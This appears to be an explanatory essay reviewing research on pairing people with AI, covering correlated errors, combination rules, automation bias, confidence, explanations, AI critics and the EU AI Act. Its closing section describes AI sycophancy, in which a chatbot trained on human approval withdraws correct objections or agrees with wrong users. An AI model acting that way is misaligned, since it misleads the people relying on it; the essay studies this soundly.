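People often argue for pairing a person with an AI on the grounds that the two are "different", which can mean at least three things. They may differ in accuracy, like the pair in the example, but with accuracies of 80 and 85 percent, they could both be wrong on anywhere from 0 to 15 percent of cases. They may have different information, as when a nurse knows what language a patient speaks but the algorithm's input doesn't include it. Or they may be wrong on different cases, which is necessary for one to correct the other.

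Different information often leads to different errors, but not always. A doctor who has examined a patient and an AI that has read the patient's records can both miss a disease when its symptoms are atypical. People and AI can also make different errors from the same information, and the best-known study of this gave people and machines the same pictures.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) distorted 1,200 photographs of objects in 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, with four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. They collected about 29,000 classifications from 145 people, who also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers labelled the same images and gave a probability for every category. On some images, all six people who judged the image were right and highly confident while at most one classifier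 was right. On others, the pattern was reversed.

Steyvers and colleagues built a statistical model to combine two parties' judgments. It assumes that each party has a hidden score for how well each label fits an image, and that the correct label tends to score higher. The two parties' scores may also rise and fall together, to a degree measured by a latent correlation. The model gets a classifier's scores from its probabilities, but infers a person's from their chosen label and confidence rating. Steyvers and colleagues fitted the model to images with known answers, then used it to find the most probable label for the rest.

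The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. Because of this lower correlation, combining a person's judgments with those of a less accurate classifier could give better results than combining the judgments of two people. Likewise, combining a classifier's judgments with those of a less accurate person could give better results than combining those of two classifiers.

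AlexNet, one of the five classifiers, was sometimes so inaccurate that a person did better when paired with a second person instead. Across 320 comparisons, a person and a classifier together beat both two people and two classifiers only when the difference in accuracy between the person and the classifier fell within a fairly narrow range. Under the theory Steyvers and colleagues derived from their model, this range would widen if the correlation fell to zero, but it would still have limits. On the noisiest images, mixed pairs reached 75 percent accuracy when the model used both parties' confidence ratings and corrected for their typical mistakes in each category, and 64 percent when it did neither.

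Nobody in this experiment saw anyone else's answer. A program combined the judgments, so the results measure the potential gain from combining them, not how much people would have gained by talking to a classifier or looking at its labels. The classifiers are also long out of date.

### Measurements with language models

Later studies repeated the exercise with language models, though not with today's strongest ones. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024), 171 neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models had to tell the real abstract of a study from a version with altered results. The models were more accurate than the experts, but the three models had difficulty with similar items, while the experts had difficulty with different ones. For every combination of models, adding a human expert improved the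 accuracy of a regression that weighted each judgment by its confidence. When the regression ignored confidence, adding the expert no longer reliably helped.

Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were not the best available, and test items on which the models' lead over people was smaller, because they expected a vastly superior partner to hinder synergy. Their result therefore shows that a somewhat weaker person can improve a team, but it does not show what happens when the gap is large.

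The largest comparison is in medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of five language models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,133 written cases with more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. The models left the correct diagnosis off their five-diagnosis lists in 34 to 54 percent of cases. When a given model missed it, an individual physician named it 30 to 38 percent of the time.

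Individual physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49 percent of cases and the best model in 34 percent. These figures imply that both missed it in about 24 percent, more than the roughly 17 percent expected if their errors were independent. But in about 10 percent of cases, the physician had the right diagnosis and the model did not. Adding the best or second-best model to a group of physicians also helped more than adding another physician. Those models were more accurate than the average physician, however, which weakens this result as support for the finding about partners of the other kind.

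In all seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, the doctor and the AI were also wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent. The excess was negligible for spinal X-rays (4.9 percent of readings against an expected 4.7) and large for colorectal endoscopy (13 percent against 6). The colorectal result is the most informative of the seven. The X-ray study used only 12 images, and researchers had simulated the AI in the other five studies, so the overlap in those five depends partly on how they chose the AI's mistakes.

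Campagner and colleagues argue that synergy comes from "functional de-correlation" between human and AI errors, and point to the X-ray study, where accuracy rose by nine points. The overlap figures only partly support this. The knee study had almost as little excess overlap as the X-ray study (5.4 percent against 4.7) but no synergy in these counts, while the colorectal study had synergy despite many shared errors. A pair can correct errors that only one member makes, but whether it does depends on how well it settles disagreements.

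Newer work on language models mostly examines the kinds of mistakes they make. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in an everyday problem about cause and effect can lead both people and models to answer wrongly. Both did well on a sentence about soup where the missing word was "warmer", but badly on a nearly identical one where the soup stood on a table and got colder. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared wrong answers on 56 reasoning tasks where people and models had both made at least one mistake, and found that the mistakes fell into similar categories. These results weaken the assumption that a machine's errors will be unlike a person's. They don't establish how much the errors of a person and a model overlap, because the two can make the same kind of mistake on different problems.

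Models resemble each other more closely. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to pick the same wrong option. This tendency is substantially stronger between models that share a developer or an architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. Part of this may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often closer to the truth than the others and better models would be more likely to choose it. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first should still expect less protection than two independent opinions would give, and the problem may grow as models improve.

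An advantage of questions with many possible answers is that two wrong answers can differ. If a doctor and a model name different wrong diseases, their disagreement is a sign that something needs checking, but there is no such sign if they both name the same one. For open-ended questions, researchers should therefore count both how often the two parties are wrong together and how often they give the same wrong answer.

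### Counting the same evidence twice

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study overlap in information rather than in errors, and ask what happens when people overlook it. In what they call correlation neglect, a person treats the AI's advice as independent of her own judgment, although both rest partly on the same evidence.

One of their examples shows how much independence can matter. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient and nothing else is known, the probability of disease is 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, it is 83 percent. But if the AI's flag simply repeats the doctor's because both depend on the same shadow on an X-ray, the probability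 is still 6.5 percent, and a doctor who neglects the correlation will believe it is 83 percent.

The model behind this describes a person and an AI who estimate an unknown quantity from many small clues. Each sees some of the clues. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Three other quantities measure the amount of evidence, in the sense that an estimate with more evidence has less variance: τ₀ for what was known beforehand, τ_H for the person's evidence and τ_A for the AI's. The average squared error of a person who combines her own estimate with the AI's as though they were independent is then

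1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error she would have if the two estimates were independent. The second is the error added by their overlap, which is zero when λ is zero. The person alone has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI alone has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). Comparing these with the sum of the two terms shows whether the person, the AI or the combination does best.

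Four regimes follow. Human augmentation and synergy (which the paper calls complementarity) are familiar. The other two are impairment, where the person does worse with the AI than without it, and automation, where the AI alone does best. The table gives the boundaries when the person's evidence and the prior knowledge each count as one unit.

| Share of the AI's clues the person already has | AI advice makes her worse | Synergy | AI alone does best |
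|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI evidence below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | AI evidence below 0.68 | Between 0.68 and 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Always | Never | Above 1.00 |

When the person already knows few of the AI's clues, even a weak AI helps. When she already knows more than half of them, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, because it adds little new evidence and she counts the old evidence twice. When this overlap is very high, the pair is not the best choice at any level of ability. At 85 percent overlap, the advice makes her decisions worse at every level of AI evidence the model allows. The person alone does best when that level is below 1.00, and the AI alone does best when it is above 1.00.

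Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This holds only if the AI's evidence can keep growing. The AI may run out of new clues before it reaches the threshold if much of the person's evidence is never recorded, as in a bedside examination. In their model, people who correctly allowed for the overlap between their evidence and the AI's would never do worse with the AI than without it, so better training or displays that separate new evidence from old could postpone automation.

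Amin and colleagues present only theory and leave it to others to measure λ in real tasks. Correlation neglect is also only one way to misuse advice. The model does not cover giving the AI too little weight, as the radiologists in the knee study mostly did.

### What a fixed rule cannot guarantee

One response to these difficulties is to look for a rule that combines the two judgments safely. A rule that uses only average accuracies has to treat every case alike. For example, if the pair from the first table follows the AI in a random 60 percent of cases and the person in the rest, its accuracy is 83 percent, between the person's 80 and the AI's 85.

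Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) prove a general version of this in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*. They divide cases into types and assume that the pair's average error on each type depends only on the person's error and the algorithm's error, and lies between the two. Synergy is then impossible if each party's error is the same on every type, if one party is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the person always gets the same weight.

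In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient, and the doctor's view gets a weight of 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

| | Doctor's error, types 1 and 2 | Algorithm's error, types 1 and 2 | Pair's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller differences | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.53 |
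| Larger differences | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.45 |

Both rows have the same averages and weights, but only the second has synergy. Synergy occurs exactly when the gap between the average errors, multiplied by the average weight on the doctor, is smaller than the covariance between the weight on the doctor and the algorithm's error minus the doctor's. The pair has to give the doctor more weight in cases where the algorithm is relatively weak, and enough more to make up for her larger average error.

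The pair can have synergy even when the doctor and the algorithm both do worse on the same type of patient. Donahue and colleagues give another example in which this happens because the doctor's error rises much more than the algorithm's. But synergy in this model requires a type of patient on which the doctor is at least as good as the algorithm, and the pair can't improve on her there. In the second row above, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the pair.

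The assumption that the pair's error always lies between the two separate errors is strong. It rules out the outcome an interactionist would most like to see, in which the parties discuss the question and reach an answer that neither had at the start.

Knowing each party's confidence in the particular case is not enough for a guarantee either. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider yes-or-no decisions in which every party gives a calibrated probability, meaning that events it rates at 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time. They prove that any rule for turning these probabilities into a decision must essentially always follow the same party if it is never to do worse than the least accurate party, whatever the situation. Campagner and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from the paper, a limit on rules that use overall accuracy.

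The pair with 12 shared errors shows why. Suppose the person is 85 percent confident in 80 cases and 60 percent confident in 20, while the AI is about 91 percent confident in 80 and 60 percent confident in 20. Both are calibrated. The more confident party could be right in all 11 disagreements, in which case following it gives 88 percent accuracy, or wrong in all 11, in which case following it gives 77 percent, which is worse than either party alone. The pair cannot tell which is true from the probabilities alone, because a party that is right in 85 percent of the cases where it is 85 percent confident may be right more or less often when the other disagrees.

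The theorem has one exception. A calibrated party that is completely certain is always right, so the other can safely defer to it. Peng and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. However, the guarantee does not cover a party that is only 95 percent sure, and people who feel certain are sometimes wrong.

The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee in every possible situation, so it does not show that synergy is rare. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around it. The first requires independent judgments, which nobody can ensure between a person and an AI. The second requires data on how the two behave together. Steyvers and colleagues and Yáñez and colleagues both used the second way, fitting their successful combination methods to cases with known answers. A clinic could do the same with a record of its past disagreements.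 A doctor can also examine the patient again to get information that is not available to a rule limited to two probabilities.

### Training an AI to make different errors

If shared errors limit correction, developers could try to build an AI that makes different errors from people. Steyvers and colleagues suggest using different mechanisms or a different training objective to make its advice more independent. Amin and colleagues propose training it to predict what people miss, but neither paper tests the idea.

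In the running example, suppose such training lowers the AI's accuracy from 85 to 82 percent but cuts the shared errors from 12 to 4. The pair now disagrees on 30 cases instead of 11, and its ceiling rises from 88 to 96 percent. If people settle 65 percent of disagreements correctly, the training raises the pair's accuracy from about 84 to 85.5 percent. If they settle only half correctly, it lowers the pair's accuracy from 82.5 to 81 percent. The training helps only if people settle more than 58 percent correctly, a rate that the endoscopists in the colorectal study exceeded and the radiologists in the knee study did not reach.

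An important objection is that unfamiliar errors may be harder to notice. A radiologist knows which shadows tend to fool her colleagues and may check for them, but she may not know what misleads a classifier. In the example, the new training would lose its benefit if the share of disagreements settled correctly fell from 65 to 60 percent.

The noisy photographs give some reason to doubt the objection, because they included images that nearly all the classifiers got wrong and every human judge got right with high confidence. Those people would probably have rejected the classifiers' labels. But a car is easy to recognise, whereas a doctor can't see directly whether a rare diagnosis is correct, and a mistake several steps back in a fluent argument can be hard to spot.

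An experiment could settle much of this by giving two comparable groups of people equally accurate AIs, with one group's AI trained for low overlap with human errors. Researchers would need to record how often each group disagreed with its AI and what share of those disagreements it resolved correctly. They would also need to measure the overlap again after months of use, in case people's errors had become more like the AI's.

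## People correcting the AI

To correct an AI's error, a person has to notice that something may be wrong, judge that her own view is better, act on that judgment and turn out to be right. Failure at any of these steps leaves the decision wrong, but the remedies differ. A radiologist who overlooks an abnormality the software missed needs something to draw her attention to it. One who sees it but accepts the software's answer anyway needs a reason to trust her own judgment, or perhaps a simpler way to overrule the software.

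People often fail to notice an AI's errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants gave feedback on AI-written plans and drafts, and generally judged them less accurately when researchers had planted errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of reasoning questions with a language model. When nobody told them the right answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38 percent of the time.

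People can also know that an AI is unreliable and follow it anyway. In another of these experiments, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. One group's assistant argued for the wrong answer to each of the first four questions, and these students later rated it as often wrong (5.6 on a seven-point scale). On the fifth question, it argued against whatever answer they had given, and 61 percent switched to its answer. The students had been unsure about that question, and Jones and colleagues estimated that, across all groups, about 40 percent would have switched by chance. Even so, the assistant's four errors should have made them less willing to switch.

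People who reject an AI's wrong answer may still not find the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 low-confidence questions on which people saw a model's two candidate answers. When the model's suggestion was wrong, 61 percent of responses adopted it, and only 29 percent of those that rejected it were correct. When a decision has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects the wrong one is right, so experiments with yes-or-no diagnoses make correction look easier than it is.

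### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, gave the best-known example of a justified correction. As the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* describes it, a formula gives a man a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema, but the clinician knows that he has recently broken his leg, so she should overrule the formula. A better statistical method would not help unless someone also entered the fact about the leg, and such facts are too rare and varied for a formula to include them all.

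Campagner and colleagues turn the example into a formal condition. The person must sometimes correctly find a disease the AI missed, and sometimes correctly rule out one it reported. Most experts probably meet this condition, but it is much weaker than human correction because it doesn't limit how often they wrongly overrule the AI.

In a 1989 article that CogSci Summaries quotes, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and that predictions are more accurate overall when people rely on the formula alone.

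Suppose a formula makes 1,000 predictions and gets 900 right. Twenty of its errors involve an exceptional fact like a broken leg, and the clinician spots all of them. But she also sees 60 exceptions that are not real, and the formula is right in about 55 of those cases. If she overrules it in all 80 cases, she gains 25 correct predictions and loses 55, so accuracy falls from 90 to 87 percent.

Bayes' rule gives a test for when a fact justifies an exception. To overturn a prediction that is 90 percent likely to be right, the fact must be more than nine times as common when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. A leg in plaster easily meets this standard, but a feeling that this patient is different usually won't, even if it contains some real information.

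The example also works differently with a chatbot, because the user can mention the leg. The AI can then correct its own prediction if the user realises the fact matters and the model gives it enough weight.

Models can also fail on whole groups of unfamiliar cases. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people and AI on cases unlike the model's training data, such as younger defendants when the model had learned from older ones. Human-AI pairs tended to do worse than the AI alone on familiar cases. The gap narrowed on unfamiliar ones, and the pairs occasionally did slightly better than the AI at predicting whether defendants would reoffend. People were also less likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions about unfamiliar defendants. But when guessing someone's profession from a short biography, people agreed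 with the AI more on unfamiliar cases, so they do not always become more sceptical when they should.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, where she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. Someone who sensibly defers to an AI that is right 95 percent of the time will also accept some of its errors, so a wrong decision does not prove automation bias.

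*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says the clearest estimate comes from a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

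| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns is larger than the harm from bad advice, because good advice probably raised the figures in the first column. Still, very experienced radiologists would be unlikely to misread more than half of those mammograms on their own.

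Newer trials find a similar effect with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and critically evaluating its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 70 percent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 20). Because these scores average all six cases, the loss in the three cases with errors was about 28 points if the errors didn't affect the other three.

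Both groups had access to the AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Shaw and Nave (2026) made that comparison in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles instead of medical cases. They gave 359 people seven questions, each with an appealing wrong answer. People without AI got 46 percent right. Others could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and to give confident wrong answers to the rest. These people got 71 percent right when GPT-4o was correct and 32 percent when it was wrong.

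People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 80 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the chatbot's wrong answers were the same appealing ones that people tend to give on their own, so some of those who followed it would have made the mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure of the harm. People opened the chat on 53 percent of the questions where the chatbot was wrong. If access made no difference on the rest, accuracy fell by about 27 points when they did open it. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback after each question did not remove the effect.

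Doctors in most of the seven clinical studies relied too little on the AI, which seems to conflict with these findings, but those doctors had already committed to a diagnosis. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in a fact-checking experiment that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. People may therefore hold on to a view they already have, but not bother to form one when the AI seems confident.

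### Confidence that separates right from wrong

A person with her own opinion has to decide whether to trust it over the AI's. Her confidence helps her decide only if it is higher when she is right than when she is wrong. The degree to which it is higher is called metacognitive sensitivity. Suppose a doctor makes 100 diagnoses, 80 of them right, and records her confidence in each. Her metacognitive sensitivity is high if she was much more confident in the 80 right diagnoses than in the 20 wrong ones.

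| Confidence | Right diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| High | 48 | 4 |
| Medium | 24 | 6 |
| Low | 8 | 10 |

If a doctor trusts only the diagnoses she is highly confident about, she trusts 60 percent of her right ones and 20 percent of her wrong ones. If she also trusts those with medium confidence, the figures are 90 and 50 percent. A type 2 ROC curve plots these pairs of percentages for every confidence cut-off. The area under the curve, here 0.76, is the chance that a randomly chosen right diagnosis has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 means that her confidence is useless for telling the two apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The curve is called "type 2" because it shows how well she distinguishes her own right answers from her wrong ones, whereas an ordinary ROC curve shows how well someone distinguishes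 sick patients from healthy ones.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) distinguishes metacognitive sensitivity from calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The doctor is right in 92 percent of her high-confidence diagnoses, 80 percent of the medium ones and 44 percent of the low ones, so she would be perfectly calibrated if she stated those percentages. If she said 99, 95 and 90 percent, she would be overconfident, but her metacognitive sensitivity would be the same because the order would not change. A doctor who was right 80 percent of the time and said "80 percent" for every diagnosis would be perfectly calibrated overall but have no metacognitive sensitivity. Rescaling the numbers can fix poor calibration, but it cannot make confidence distinguish correct diagnoses from incorrect ones if it didn't before.

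The same percentages determine how often she would correct an AI. The AI from the earlier example is right in 85 of 100 cases, with errors independent of hers, so she alone is right in 12 cases and the AI alone in 17. If she overrules it only when she is highly confident, she does so rightly about 7 times (60 percent of 12) and wrongly about 3 times (20 percent of 17), and the pair reaches almost 89 percent accuracy. With an AI that is right in 97 cases, she alone is right in 2.4 and the AI alone in 19.4. Under the same rule, she overrules it rightly 1.4 times and wrongly 3.9 times, and the pair's accuracy falls below 95 percent because her confidence, though as informative as before, is not informative enough to justify overruling the more accurate AI.

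This calculation assumes that her confidence predicts her accuracy as well in disagreements as in other cases, which may be false. An unusual image that misleads her may also make her confident in her wrong answer.

Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue that an AI's sensitivity, or how closely its confidence tracks its accuracy, is the key to deciding when to trust it. They observe that people tend to trust an AI more when it reports high confidence, even if it is not accurate on the task. This habit would be useful with an AI with high sensitivity, because low confidence would direct people's attention to the answers that most need checking.

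An AI that is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong can be the better partner even if it is less accurate, and *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* derives conditions under which this happens. Suppose a person is right 75 percent of the time on every kind of case. One AI is right in 85 of 100 cases but equally confident in all of them, so she can do no better than follow it. Another is right in only 80, but these include 57 of the 60 cases where it is confident and just 23 of the 40 where it is unsure. If she follows it in the 60 and decides the other 40 herself, she gets 30 of those right, and together they get 87 of the 100 right.

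Lee and colleagues seem right to stress metacognitive sensitivity, but calling it "the key" is too strong, since the example of the 97 percent AI shows that the gap in ability can outweigh it. People also have to use the information well. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI is confident, which is concerning because a confident AI can still be wrong.

There is less evidence on people's metacognitive sensitivity when they work with AI. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* uses a related measure, meta-d′, which is zero when confidence is unrelated to accuracy. It averaged 0.13 among people who received AI guidance and 0.09 among those who received human guidance, so both groups had only a slight sense of when they were right. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, which tested people on the direction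 of moving dots, reports that metacognitive skill predicted how well they used advice. This supports Campagner and colleagues' suggestion that such skill explains good corrections, although judging dots is a very different task from judging a scan.

### Whether explanations help

Vaccaro and colleagues found no reliable effect of explanations on joint performance, although an explanation should in principle help a person catch an error by giving her something to check. Other experiments suggest possible reasons for this result.

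Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, tested unusually detailed explanations. Eighteen participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, decided 1,400 times whether to accept a classifier's identification of a bird. With each answer, the classifier showed five similar training photographs and marked the matching parts. In one condition, participants could also choose which parts of the picture the classifier should use and see whether its answer changed. By design, the classifier's original answer was wrong for half of the pictures.

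| | Participants right when the classifier was right | Participants right when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed explanation | 85% | 60% | 73% |
| Participants could steer | 87% | 59% | 74% |

Steering made no significant difference. Participants seem to have taken the classifier's consistency as a sign that it was right. When the classifier was wrong and kept giving the same answer wherever they steered it, they rejected that answer only 53 percent of the time, little better than guessing. When steering led it to the correct species, they rejected its original answer only 65 percent of the time, although they had just seen the right one. Nguyen and colleagues note that most of the birds were centred and easy to see, so steering might help more with cluttered pictures.

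Liu and colleagues let people change the facts of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. People can use such a tool to test a hunch or to confirm one. Participants found the AI more useful in some tasks but were not more accurate. When predicting reoffending, those with interactive explanations were more likely to fixate on age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

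Explanations can also make people defer more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Jones and colleagues found that full conversations with an assistant were much more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer. Across their experiments, assistants had an advantage in arguing for true answers only when people had been very confident in their own answers.

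A persuasive explanation can improve accuracy without helping anyone catch errors. This happens when it makes people accept more of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike, and the AI is right in most disagreements. An explanation helps people correct the AI only if it makes wrong answers easier to tell from right ones. A quotation from a patient's record can do this because the doctor can look it up. A model can write a fluent account of why a diagnosis fits whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, so such accounts often don't help.

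### Alternatives and uncertainty cues

If justifications encourage deference, it may work better to show people alternative answers or how likely the AI is to be wrong. So far the evidence for showing alternatives is weak. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, seeing the model's two leading answers helped people recognise correct suggestions but gave no significant benefit when the model was wrong. A second answer may do little to reduce people's reliance on the first, and it may also be wrong. When people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers, their results did not show the same imbalance.

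*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested uncertainty cues in a randomised trial with 72 physicians. The physicians assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues look promising, but the interval is wide, and because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial cannot show which one helped.

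### AI critics

The traffic lights in that trial also came from AI. Three language models from different families rated each recommendation, and the light showed their average. An AI that looks for faults in another AI's output is often called a critic. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes an early one, which OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into the code so that the researchers knew what the critic should find. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone, including some they would otherwise have missed. They also reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did, because they rejected some of its false alarms.

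The code critic describes a supposed fault in writing, so a programmer can look for it. With the traffic light, a physician who sees red learns only that something may be wrong, and she has to find the fault herself or trust the warning.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a critic flags 80 percent of an AI's wrong recommendations and 10 percent of its right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the physician trial's planted cases, eight out of nine warnings are justified. If only 5 percent are wrong, the critic flags 40 errors and 95 correct recommendations in every 1,000 cases, so about seven out of ten warnings are false. Physicians might then ignore the warnings or reject good advice because of them. A trial with many planted errors is therefore likely to make a critic look more useful than it would be in an ordinary clinic.

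The critic in this example also misses 10 errors in every 1,000 cases, and a green light could make a physician less likely to catch them. The risk is greater if the two models make many of the same errors.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human correction of AI a legal requirement for high-risk systems, including many used in medicine, hiring and lending. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses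 such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but planted errors still lowered their scores. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers should catch or how often they should be right when they overrule the AI. A hospital could probably comply by appointing a trained reviewer with full power to reject the AI's advice, even if most of the advice she rejected was correct.

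## The AI correcting people

To correct a person, an AI has to detect the error and report it clearly. It has to keep its position when it is right and give way when the person shows that it is wrong. The person then has to accept the objection if it is correct. If any of these steps fails, the error remains.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which an AI alert led a clinician to correct her diagnosis. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who sees patients on her own in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box on her screen prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a murmur and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The software could not listen to the boy's chest, and Njeri says she would have missed the murmur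 without the alert.

### Detecting the error and reporting it

An AI often learns about a case from the person it is supposed to correct. If a health worker never asks about a symptom, the symptom won't be in the notes, and a model that relies on the notes can't take it into account.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, measured how much missing information limits correction at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and could revise it after a language model commented on it. A physician then examined the same patient independently. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. On tests and prescriptions, these were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. Giving the model the symptoms that the physician had noted improved its feedback, but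 closed only a small part of the gap between the two plans. Missing information therefore explains some of the model's failures, but probably not most of them.

Physicians can be wrong too, so Abaluck and colleagues also used laboratory tests. The model's feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary tract infection that came back negative. They did not find significantly more cases of these three conditions with the feedback.

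An AI may also detect an error and report it badly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) argues that the way a model objects affects whether the user takes the point, and describes models' responses to factual errors as ambiguous and ineffective. Suppose someone asks how many days of antibiotics will cure the flu. A reply might list the usual lengths of treatment and mention halfway through that antibiotics don't work on viruses. A researcher could count this as a correction, but a hurried reader might take away only the number of days.

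### Keeping its position when it is right

A sycophantic AI may withdraw a correct objection or never raise it. The usual explanation is that developers train chatbots on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted approval. Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that people's judgments tend to favour answers that match the user's beliefs, according to *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026). This training therefore rewards agreement as well as accuracy, and the two conflict when the user is wrong.

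Approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Passerini and colleagues also point to the human writing that models learn from, in which people often try to meet each other's expectations. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the usual explanation and measures sycophancy at different stages of training, including before a model has learned to chat. If a model already repeats its users' views at that stage, correcting the approval data would not be enough. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that later training for warmth also increased sycophancy.

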